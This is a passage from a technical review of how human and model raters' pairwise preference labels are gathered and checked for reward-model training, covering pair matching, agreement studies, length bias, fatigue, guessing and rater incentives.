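| Gap of 2.5 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

At the spread of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, the original software would need about 44% fewer judgements than random pairing. The safer gap of 1.5 would save about 16%, and a gap of 2.5 would be worse than random pairing. For the GCSE essays, with a spread of about 1.5, random pairs would carry 0.145 units of information each, so a gap of 1.5 would save almost nothing. Matching saves much more when the pool varies widely in quality and judges can easily tell the difference, because random pairing then produces many one-sided comparisons.

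Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, also weaken the case for trying to save comparisons. They analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, fewer than earlier guidelines recommended. They accept scale separation reliability as a stand-in for agreement between groups of judges, but recommend a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The stricter threshold would not have caught the problem in the GCSE study, where the uncorrected reliability under adaptive pairing was 0.97, or in the simulations where random data produced values above 0.8.

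### Exam scripts and training responses

Ten comparisons per item would be a lot for a language-model developer. Each response typically appears in one pair, so the developer pays for half a label per response. Ten comparisons would raise that to five labels, and the money would usually be better spent on new prompts. An exam board can't spend the money on other scripts instead, because every candidate needs a grade. A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so its accuracy depends on what it learns from all the pairs together.

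A response that appears only once can't have a lucky win that determines its next opponent, which removes one cause of inflation. A similar problem can arise if a developer trains a reward model on early labels and uses its scores to match the next batch of responses. Responses that the model overrates would then be paired with each other, and the labels would do little to correct the shared error. The exam studies suggest setting aside some randomly drawn pairs as a safeguard and testing the reward model on them.

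*How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes "simplified pairs", a design that exam researchers use to find out whether one version of an exam was harder than another. The design uses each script only once, and a study may include several hundred pairs. The researchers match scripts only loosely, recommending pairs whose marks differ by anything from −20% to +20% of the maximum, and they fit a single regression to all the decisions. They are estimating a relationship that all the pairs share, which is closer to training a reward model than to grading candidates. Unlike a developer comparing responses, they have marks for every script before the judging starts.

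Trained examiners comparing essays that answer the same question also have an easier task than raters who move from a medical query to a poem, so the exam results may overstate how well people judge close pairs of chatbot responses.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested random and matched pairing with a language model as the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compared the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One version paired papers at random, with about ten comparisons per paper, and updated their scores with the Elo formula from chess. The other matched papers in an eight-round Swiss tournament. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human reviewers' scores, and the Swiss scores 0.08. On all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlations were 0.14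 for Elo and 0.11 for Swiss.

These results don't show that random pairing is better, because Huang and Zhou also scored the two versions differently. Their Swiss scores counted each paper's wins, ties and losses but ignored the strength of its opponents. After matching, a good paper that wins half its comparisons against other good papers therefore gets the same score as a mediocre paper that wins half against other mediocre papers. The Goldsmiths system avoided this problem by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula after the Swiss rounds. When Huang and Zhou repeated the test on the 232 papers with two other models, the Swiss scores did slightly better than Elo both times, although none of the four correlations was above 0.14.

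## Annotation studies: agreement on close pairs and between expert and general raters

Annotation studies measure how often people who compare AI-written responses agree with each other, and occasionally with their own earlier judgements. Most of these studies examine only the labels. Some also examine reward models, but none examine the chatbot that a developer would train.

### Agreement when systems differ more

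In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts with advanced degrees, four of them computer scientists, to compare long research reports that six AI systems had written in answer to computer-science questions. For each question, an expert read and ranked three reports, with ties allowed, which took 45 to 50 minutes and produced three preference pairs. Two experts ranked each set of three, and they gave the same label on 55.0% of the resulting 600 pairs.

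Hwang and colleagues then recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems. The last column shows how often an automated scorer with a language model as its judge agreed with the experts.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Scorer with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One high, one medium, one low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
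| Highest and lowest only | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement stayed near 55% among the best systems and rose when the set included a weak one, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for wider quality gaps. The size of the rise is uncertain. If all six systems appeared equally often, each pairing came up about 40 times, so the 73.1% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Hwang and colleagues also chose the high and low systems from the same rankings they used to measure agreement, which tends to exaggerate the rise.

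A wide quality gap within a pair helped the automated scorer much more than it helped the experts. A developer who tests an automated judge on such pairs will therefore overestimate how well it handles close ones.

### The same rater after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. A model had written one answer with access to personal details about the user and the other without them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of these pairs. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

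Under a simple model, these figures imply an error rate for single labels. Suppose a person has a settled preference on each pair and departs from it at random with probability e each time. The two choices then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2. Under this model, about one label in five goes against the rater's own preference. The rate is about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The model ignores ties, but participants who answered "about the same" the second time were counted as inconsistent. It also treats every change of mind as a mistake, when someone may have needed a different answer three days later.

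The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences fits the idea that people are less consistent on close pairs, but the evidence is weak because, with so few comparisons, the gap has a standard error of about 11 points. The team nevertheless removed all ties and slight preferences before testing its reward model, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgements. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of these clear preferences for people it had not been trained on. If 15% of the labels were slips, a model that knew everyone's settled preferences would have scored only about 85%.

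### Ties and forced choices

Agreement rates also depend on whether raters may call a tie. When two responses are equally good, raters who must choose one will agree only half the time, but raters allowed to call a tie can agree by both doing so.

Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called two reports a tie and the other named a winner. They report that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit could add at most 22.5 points, so they seem to have calculated the higher figure by giving these cases full credit or leaving them out. The experts would have named opposite winners on about 17% of pairs if the cases got full credit, or about 11% if they were left out. Either way, in most of their disagreements one expert called a tie and the other named a winner.

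Many developers discard ties before training, which removes the pairs that could teach a reward model to give two responses similar scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) discarded ties from a dataset in which they made up 26% of the judgements. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese paintings, kept ties by using an extended Bradley–Terry formula that gives a tie its own probability.

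Forcing raters to choose keeps close pairs in the data, but raters who see a tie have to guess. Random guesses do little harm in large numbers, since about half will favour each response and the estimated scores will be close. A rater who always picks the longer response in close calls does more harm. The labels will be consistent even though the rater had no real preference, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

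### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair, so the dataset is useful for comparing the two groups. MultiPref was built on the assumption that raters within a group were interchangeable. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested that assumption and found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs.

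Each group had only two raters, so an analyst needs a rule for split votes. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs under one rule and 29.8% under another. Jha's main analysis therefore kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other named a winner. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

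Despite these differences, both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Differences on single pairs largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, so switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by less than three points. The matching order was also partly luck. Only 0.8 points separated one pair of neighbouring models, and when Jha resampled the data, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples. Jha estimates that the same shifts would reorder a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

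The reversals on single pairs don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because noise alone can produce them. If four identical raters are split into two groups of two, and each rater picks the better response 82% of the time (a quality gap of 1.5), the groups will choose opposite winners in 9% of the cases where both are unanimous. Real raters who disagree half the time are probably noisier than this.

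The changes in win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Their standard deviation across the six models was 1.9 points, while chance would produce at most about 1.2 if each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons. The two groups therefore seem to have somewhat different tastes, but the average effect is small.

Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers did not differ more on close pairs. Their labels diverged on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of the middle group and 51.4% of pairs from the most widely separated models. This seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' result, but MultiPref is a weak test of closeness because its best and worst models differ by only about 20 points of win rate, and the gap between two models is a rough guide to the gap between two particular responses. The three percentages also average almost exactly the 49.8% that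 Jha reports for one of the rules for split votes. If Jha used that rule here, much of the divergence came from the rule and would not depend on the quality gap.

### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models to judge responses in place of people, and check them against human labels. Jha had three open-weight models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. On pairs where a judge gave consistent answers in both orders, all three models agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Over all pairs, the differences were only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were too small to rule out chance.

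Swapping the order of the two responses also reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. The most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, which contradicts Jha's initial explanation that noise was hiding a stronger lean. The judges may have learned the lean from preference data written mostly by crowdworkers, but Jha had no information about their training data. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should say which humans, because the agreement rate may differ by several points between groups.

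### What one label does to a reward model

A ranking of models averages over thousands of labels, but a reward model learns from each label separately, and a wrong label pushes the scores of the two responses in the wrong direction. Jha therefore argues that differences between rater pools can affect reward models even when they don't affect rankings. This is a conjecture, as Jha did not train any reward models.

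The harm from changed labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, so that raters prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 9.2% of labels flip at random, that rate falls to 81%, and a reward model trained on many such pairs would learn a gap of about 1.5. The scores would be closer together but still in the right order. The developer would need more data, and the KL penalty would restrain the policy more because the rewards would be smaller.

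Suppose instead that the flipped labels mostly come from pairs in which crowdworkers prefer a confident answer and experts prefer a cautious one. More crowdworker data would not help, because the reward model would learn the crowd's taste more precisely. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the reversal rate alone. Checking whether the reversed pairs share features, such as length or tone, would be a better test.

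### Lawyers, checklists and longer answers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, built quality differences into the documents rather than relying on raters to define quality. They instructed one language model to write three legal documents for each of 30 tasks, one "excellent", one "good" and one "intermediate". The instructions varied six qualities together, including depth, precision and completeness. The 51 lawyers who judged the documents had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs and had to choose one from each pair, or scored each document against a rubric, a checklist written by legal experts.

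Lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 66.9% of comparisons. The higher-level document got the better rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took longer (a median of 4.7 minutes per document, against 1.9 minutes per comparison). Documents from different levels received the same points on a given rubric item about three-quarters of the time, which helps explain why the totals separated them poorly.

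Lawyers found close pairs harder to rank. In a subset of 300 comparisons, they chose "excellent" over "intermediate" 74.4% of the time but over "good" only 64.2%. After pooling all the lawyers' comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that neighbouring levels came out in the intended order 88% of the time and the two extremes 97% of the time. Two lawyers judging the same task and the same two levels favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from independent raters who each picked the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). Pooling many judgements can therefore produce a reliable ranking even when individual lawyers often disagree.

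Length explains much of this success. The higher-level document was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in those 300 pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one, and asked the same lawyers to compare the pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Longer documents may contain more useful analysis, so this isn't a pure measure of bias. But a reward model trained on the original labels could have predicted them well from word count alone.

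Zhao and colleagues also found that experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Five experts in each of three categories of Chinese painting judged 50 works both ways. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

Experts compared paintings only within a category, so the comparisons could not put landscapes and flower paintings on one scale. To do so, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings on which experts agreed most as fixed reference points for all three categories. A developer with a stratified pool of responses could similarly ask for scores on a few responses at every level instead of comparing responses across levels. This would work only if raters used the scale in the same way at each level.

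### Ranking preferences by strength

Response times might show how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But 20 seconds may be fast for one rater and slow for another, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares strength signals only within a stratum, such as one rater's judgements of texts of similar length. These strata group comparisons that raters have already made, so they don't affect which responses are compared.

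1. Sort the comparisons into strata.
2. Within each stratum, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example from the fastest decision to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make its score gaps follow the ranking. A gap here is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

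The training loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings. The probability that a comparison ranks first is the exponential of its score gap divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the score gaps in the ranking. The same rule gives the probability for each later place, using only the remaining comparisons.

Suppose a rater made one fast choice and one slow one, and the reward model gives them gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.94. If the gaps were swapped, the loss would be 1.67, so training would push the model to widen the gap for the fast choice. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.68 in both cases, because it rewards higher scores for the preferred responses without regard to which choice was faster. The imaginary comparison, whose gap is zero, preserves the incentive to score preferred responses higher, since a negative gap would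 rank a real comparison below it. With one comparison in a stratum, the method reduces to the ordinary loss.

In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues created 50 comparisons from five groups of raters who worked at different speeds. When choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, ordinary training predicted 76.9% of new preferences correctly and ResponseRank 80.8%. Ranking all the response times together, without strata, gave 71.0%, which was worse than ordinary training, which ignores response times. When all the simulated raters worked at the same speed, accuracy was nearly the same with strata (80.7%) and without them (80.6%).

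Results on real data were more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using three signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. Agreement among the four raters who judged each pair worked best, improving the score by 3.0 points without any strata. Raters' own stated strength, ranked separately for each rater, added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time performed poorly even when ranked within strata defined by rater and eight bands of text length, possibly because the recorded times included time spent on extra questions about each pair.

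Kaufmann and colleagues note that the agreement signal lets a developer match the results of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four raters, so the method would take about 2.8 times as many labels as judging every pair once. Agreement may also help by exposing bad labels rather than by measuring preference strength. The study's training data used one rater's choice for each pair, and a choice that the other three contradicted would fall to the bottom of the ranking.

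### Error or difference of view

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have different preferences. Collecting more labels helps only with mistakes. A developer can estimate the two causes separately by having several people judge the same pairs, then having each person judge them again later.

Suppose raters repeat their own choices 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, and slip independently. If they all had the same settled preferences, they would also agree with each other 68% of the time. If any two of them agree only 59% of the time, the difference must come from opposing views. Calling the share of pairs on which they have the same settled preference m,

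0.68m + 0.32(1 − m) = 0.59

which gives m = 0.75. They would have opposite preferences on a quarter of the pairs. The 59% is invented for this example, because the people in the retest judged answers to their own questions and so had nobody to agree with. MultiPref has the opposite limitation, with several raters for each pair but no repeated judgements from the same rater.

Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider 151 cases in which their judgement of whether a passage was relevant differed from the automated scorer's. Experts saw the scorer's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their original judgement, switch, or call the matter subjective. They kept their judgement in about 15% to 17% of cases, both on questions close to their field and on questions they had written about their own research. On questions close to their field, they more often switched to the scorer's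 judgement, while on their own questions they more often called the difference subjective. Disagreements among people who know a subject well may therefore involve fewer mistakes and more differences of opinion.

The five experts also seemed to value different things. One expert's overall rankings followed their own scores for relevance and completeness most closely, while another expert gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. These differences were between individuals in a single expert pool, so sorting raters by qualifications would not have separated these experts.

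Among the lawyers, a difference of view could easily look like a lack of skill. Those with up to seven years' experience preferred the higher-level document about 74% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The higher-level documents were nearly always longer, and senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length. The pattern may also be partly chance, since only seven lawyers had at least 20 years' experience. A developer who took the intended levels as the right answers would instead conclude that the most senior lawyers were the worst judges.

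Using agreement to measure strength of preference can hide such differences. If two experts clearly prefer response A and two crowdworkers clearly prefer response B, Kaufmann and colleagues' agreement score is zero, the same as if all four had called a tie. The reward model would then learn that the responses are about equally good, although no rater thought so. Screening raters by how often they agree with the majority has a similar effect, because it removes people with unusual views along with careless ones. Showing raters a few of their earlier pairs again would help to tell these two groups apart, since careless raters will contradict their earlier choices more often than raters with unusual but settled views.

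## Studies of rater effort: fatigue, guessing and ranking against peers

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has stopped paying attention, and the choice of comparison pool can contribute to this. Raters may start to guess when a pair is so close that they see no difference, and they may get bored after hours of easy, lopsided pairs. A rater whom the developer ranks against much better colleagues may decide that the bonus is out of reach.

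All three ideas are plausible, but the closest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled tweets, scored single items or answered quizzes. None of these studies gave preference raters different comparison pools and compared their effort. The idea that lopsided pairs bore raters has the least support, because even the fatigue studies did not vary how easy the items were.

### Fatigue over a long job

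Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After training on 65 tweets, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches.

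The team interprets the longer runs of the same label as a sign that students were labelling automatically. But the trend was consistent for only two of the three students, and attentive people produce runs too. In the final dataset, 43% of the tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. An attentive student who saw them in random order would average runs of about 1.6 labels. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.85. Some of the increase could therefore come from a change in the mix of tweets.

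Agreement was most closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. The agreement score was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who work at the same time share a frame of mind, and that coursework deadlines later led them to work at different times. But all three students labelled each of 901 tweets within a minute of one another, which suggests that they were coordinating their work. The labelling software hid the students' labels from one another but could not stop them from talking. If they sat together and talked, the high early agreement would partly reflect discussion, and the later fall would partly reflect its absence.

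A study of chatbot conversations offers even weaker evidence. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, had ten employees of a technology company label conversations for two 25-minute blocks, one in a spreadsheet and one in a purpose-built tool. They conclude that annotators begin to show fatigue after about an hour, but give no figures. Every participant completed more labels in the second block than in the first, so any fatigue had not yet outweighed the benefit of practice.

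Neither study used preference pairs, which usually take longer to read than tweets. Fatigue could still distort a comparison of pools if the close pairs come last. This happens when a developer starts with random pairs and matches responses more closely as labels arrive, as the adaptive exam systems did. Raters would then be most tired when the pairs were hardest, and the developer could not tell whether fatigue or difficulty had lowered agreement. Mixing some random pairs into every session would help to separate the two effects.

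### Answers without a preference

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to preference data and trace it to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly related. They distinguish a "non-attitude", an answer given without a real preference because the task requires one, from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A constructed preference carries some information, but it may change with the wording or the moment.

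They looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. These are scores of single items, so the results apply to pairwise choices only by analogy.

In PRISM, some people scored exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, and classed 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The 57% share of non-attitudes depends on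 the researchers' judgement and applies only to this selected set of inconsistent scores.

It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main text of PRISM counts 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix counts 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) and reports using the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figures are easier to interpret. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

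To compare people, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, where the rater had scored at least five prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

If a rater's scores on privacy prompts have a variance of 450, and random sets of that rater's scores have an average variance of 900, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in random sets. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores tended to be more consistent within themes. The averages formed a continuum, with no clear split between good and bad raters.

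Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. In the statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about 51% of the remaining variance and differences between raters for about 11%. Removing a few bad raters would therefore leave most of the inconsistency.

However, the ratio does not directly measure whether raters would give the same prompt the same score again, because it compares scores for different prompts. A theme may include requests both for advice on preventing self-harm and for methods of self-harm. A careful rater would score these far apart and get a high ratio, while a rater who gave every prompt on the theme 80 would get a ratio of zero. The large differences between themes could partly reflect how varied their prompts are.

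All the PRISM inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, fell into the non-attitude class. Two competent replies to "Hello" are very close in quality, and raters have little reason to prefer either. A short answer and a thorough one to a medical question may also be close in overall quality, but a rater can have a real preference between them. A developer who wants close pairs could therefore discard prompts like greetings before matching responses, because under the earlier theory, guessing on about 11% of tied pairs is enough to erase their advantage over moderately unequal ones. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where two responses clearly differ in quality, but they did not measure how guessing changes with the quality gap.

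### Strain as a possible source of bias

Guessing pulls choice probabilities towards 50%, but a rater's state of mind might bias their choices in a particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that prolonged stress leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence they review comes mainly from content moderators, who often see violent or abusive material under heavy workloads, and they say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters.

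Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how the effect would matter if it existed. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters under strain choose the more comforting one 65% of the time. If 20% of the labels come from such raters, the overall rate is 53%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly would score the comforting response 0.12 higher. The ideal policy would then raise the odds of that response by 13% with a KL penalty of strength 1, and make them 3.3 times as high with a penalty of strength 0.1. More labels would not remove the bias, because it is systematic. The 20% and the 65% were chosen for illustration, so the size of any real effect is unknown.

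They make five predictions. Raters' taste for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content. The other four concern finished models:

- Prompts about trauma or loneliness should produce the most validating answers, and neutral questions the fewest.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation before suggesting help.
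- On borderline safety prompts, they should offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only a developer with records of each rater's work can test the prediction about exposure. Anyone can test finished models, but the results are harder to interpret because a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose. The hypothesis also matters for how developers divide a rater pool, since sending all distressing prompts to one specialist team could concentrate the strain. Developers could test the hypothesis directly by comparing that team's choices with those of rested raters on the same pairs.

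### Leaderboards and prizes

Developers can also affect effort by ranking raters against their peers. In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) tested leaderboards on unpaid people who had clicked an advertisement for a quiz about topics such as disease symptoms or film directors. Different users saw different combinations of feedback, scores and rankings.

| What users saw | Answers given | Correct answers |
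|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each question | +15% | +15% |
| How many other users had answered correctly | +3% | +4% |
| Own rank by percentage correct | −7% | −10% |
| Own rank by number correct | −1% | −1% |

The effects of rank by number correct are too small to distinguish from zero. The regression behind these figures also tends to overstate certainty when a few people give very many answers and most give only a few, as happened here.

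The leaderboards had increased participation when the site was new. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suspected that newcomers later became discouraged because the top scores had become impossible to match. In a small follow-up, they found that a leaderboard counting only the past week led to more participation than an all-time one. They published no numbers for this test, so it supports their explanation only weakly.

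People who did badly on the quizzes tended to leave, which raised the average quality of the answers. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also hired paid workers, some at five cents a question and others at $5 to $15 an hour, with a bonus for good scores in both cases. The low performers among these workers kept answering, at an accuracy barely above chance. Discouraged preference raters who need the income may also stay and guess, so a developer who tracks only how many raters leave would miss the problem.

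Feyisetan and Simperl (2019), in *Beyond monetary incentives*, studied paid workers in a contest. In each round, 100 people had just over six minutes to mark the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. Only the top one, five or ten won a prize, which was always $0.10. As they worked, they saw their own position and those of the three rivals immediately above and below.

| Prizes | Total annotations | Seconds per name |
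|---|---|---|
| Top worker only | 1,322 | 4.68 |
| Top 5 | 1,502 | 4.65 |
| Top 10 | 1,886 | 4.77 |
| Earlier study that paid everyone, with no time limit | 1,062 | 9.70 |

Paying ten winners instead of one raised output by 43%. The average per active worker hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from more people taking part. Each prize stayed at $0.10, so the total prize money also rose tenfold, and the effect of more winning places can't be separated from that of more money. Accuracy was lower in the contests than in the earlier study. The time limit may explain some of that, but a preference rater hurrying to climb a leaderboard would also be tempted to skim.

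### Why unequal rivals may weaken effort

Tournament theory, the branch of economics that studies competition for prizes, offers a reason for these patterns. Suppose two raters compete for one bonus, and each rater's performance is the sum of ability, effort and luck. If the difference in luck follows the Bradley–Terry curve, a little extra effort raises a rater's chance of winning, p, at the rate p(1 − p), the same expression that measures the information in a label. This rate is more than 80% lower when one rater is ahead by 3 on the log-odds scale than when the two are equal, because the weaker rater has little chance of winning even with extra effort and the stronger one will probably win without it. The incentive to try harder falls equally for both, so a wide ability gap can weaken both raters' effort.

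In a larger group, the result depends on how many raters win a bonus. Suppose half the raters are novices and half are specialists whose ability is 3 points higher. The table shows how much one extra point of performance raises each rater's chance of a bonus, starting from equal effort.

| Who gets the bonus | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of everyone | 0.011 | 0.153 |
| Top tenth of each tier | 0.090 | 0.090 |
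| Top half of everyone | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Top half of each tier | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the top tenth of all raters get a bonus, a novice has about a 1% chance of winning one and almost no reason to try harder. Ranking novices and specialists in separate tiers makes the novice's incentive eight times as large but cuts the specialist's by about 40%. Tiers therefore help most when a developer needs good work from both groups.

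Rewarding the top half of each tier gives a stronger incentive if bonuses stay the same size, but it takes five times as many bonuses as rewarding the top tenth. On a fixed budget, each bonus would be a fifth as large, and the incentive within tiers would fall to the equivalent of 0.05, weaker than with the top tenth. Rewarding more people would still help novices whom the developer ranks alongside specialists, raising their incentive from 0.011 to about 0.03. The model assumes that people weigh small chances correctly and care only about money, but the Quizz users competed for no money.

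Neither Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich nor Feyisetan and Simperl sorted people by ability, so their results do not test tiers. Sorting may also lead a rater near the top of a lower tier to hold back to avoid promotion, and a developer who measures ability by agreement with the majority will put careful raters with unusual tastes in the bottom tier. A fixed standard like the one in the OpenAI summarisation project avoids ranking, but it mainly motivates the people who are close to meeting it.

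### Finding raters who have stopped trying

Crowdsourcing platforms commonly hide questions with known answers among the real ones and remove workers who get too many of them wrong. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, point out that this usually discards all the removed workers' answers, so others must redo the work. Harsh checks can also drive workers away. In pilots for their contest, Feyisetan and Simperl found that qualifying questions and negative scores sharply increased the number of workers who left.

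Preference data need control pairs designed to have an obvious winner. Suppose an attentive rater chooses correctly on 95% of them, and a developer requires at least nine correct out of ten. A rater who always guesses passes about 1% of the time, and an attentive rater fails about 9% of the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of all pairs and is attentive on the rest passes about 58% of the time.

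A more serious problem is that a rater may judge the easy pairs properly and guess only on the close ones. That rater would pass the control pairs as often as an attentive one, although guessing on close pairs does the most damage in a stratified pool. Control pairs would also stand out among closely matched pairs, so raters might learn to spot them.

Repeating earlier pairs can catch guessing on close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is too few for choices between two responses. If a rater makes the same choice 68% of the time, as people did in the three-day retest of personalised answers, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 points. The developer could not reliably tell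 this rater from someone who always guesses and makes the same choice 50% of the time. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 87 repeats, or about 4% of the items for a rater with 2,000.

Raters also need repeated pairs of similar difficulty, because someone who sees mostly close pairs will look less consistent than an equally careful rater who sees pairs with a clear winner. Reversing the order of the two responses the second time would expose raters who always choose the one on the left, but not those who always choose the longer one.

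Speed alone is a poor warning sign of unreliable ratings. The Setswana students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. The unpaid Quizz users typically answered in ten seconds, while the paid workers took about a minute, but the unpaid users were more accurate because they already knew the subject. A quick choice between two responses may likewise reflect a strong preference. Timing is more useful for catching judgments made too quickly to be real, such as a verdict on two long essays after five seconds.

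### Checks that mistake dissent for carelessness

Screening raters by agreement with the majority needs no control pairs or repeated pairs, but it can fail to distinguish unusual views from carelessness. Suppose a careful rater shares the majority's preference on three-quarters of pairs and mistakenly picks the response they like less 10% of the time. This rater will agree with the majority's preference 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). A second rater who shares the majority's preference on every pair but guesses on 60% of them will also agree 70% of the time. If shown the same pairs again, the careful rater would repeat their choice 82% of the time and the guesser 58%.

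Jin and colleagues describe a kind of question that suggests a safer way to check rater effort. People may reasonably disagree about whether clothes in a photograph are fashionable, but they should agree that a photograph with nobody in it shows no fashionably dressed person. A control pair for preference raters could likewise pair a sensible answer with one that ignores the prompt. Pairing a cautious answer with a confident one would instead test whether raters share the developer's taste.

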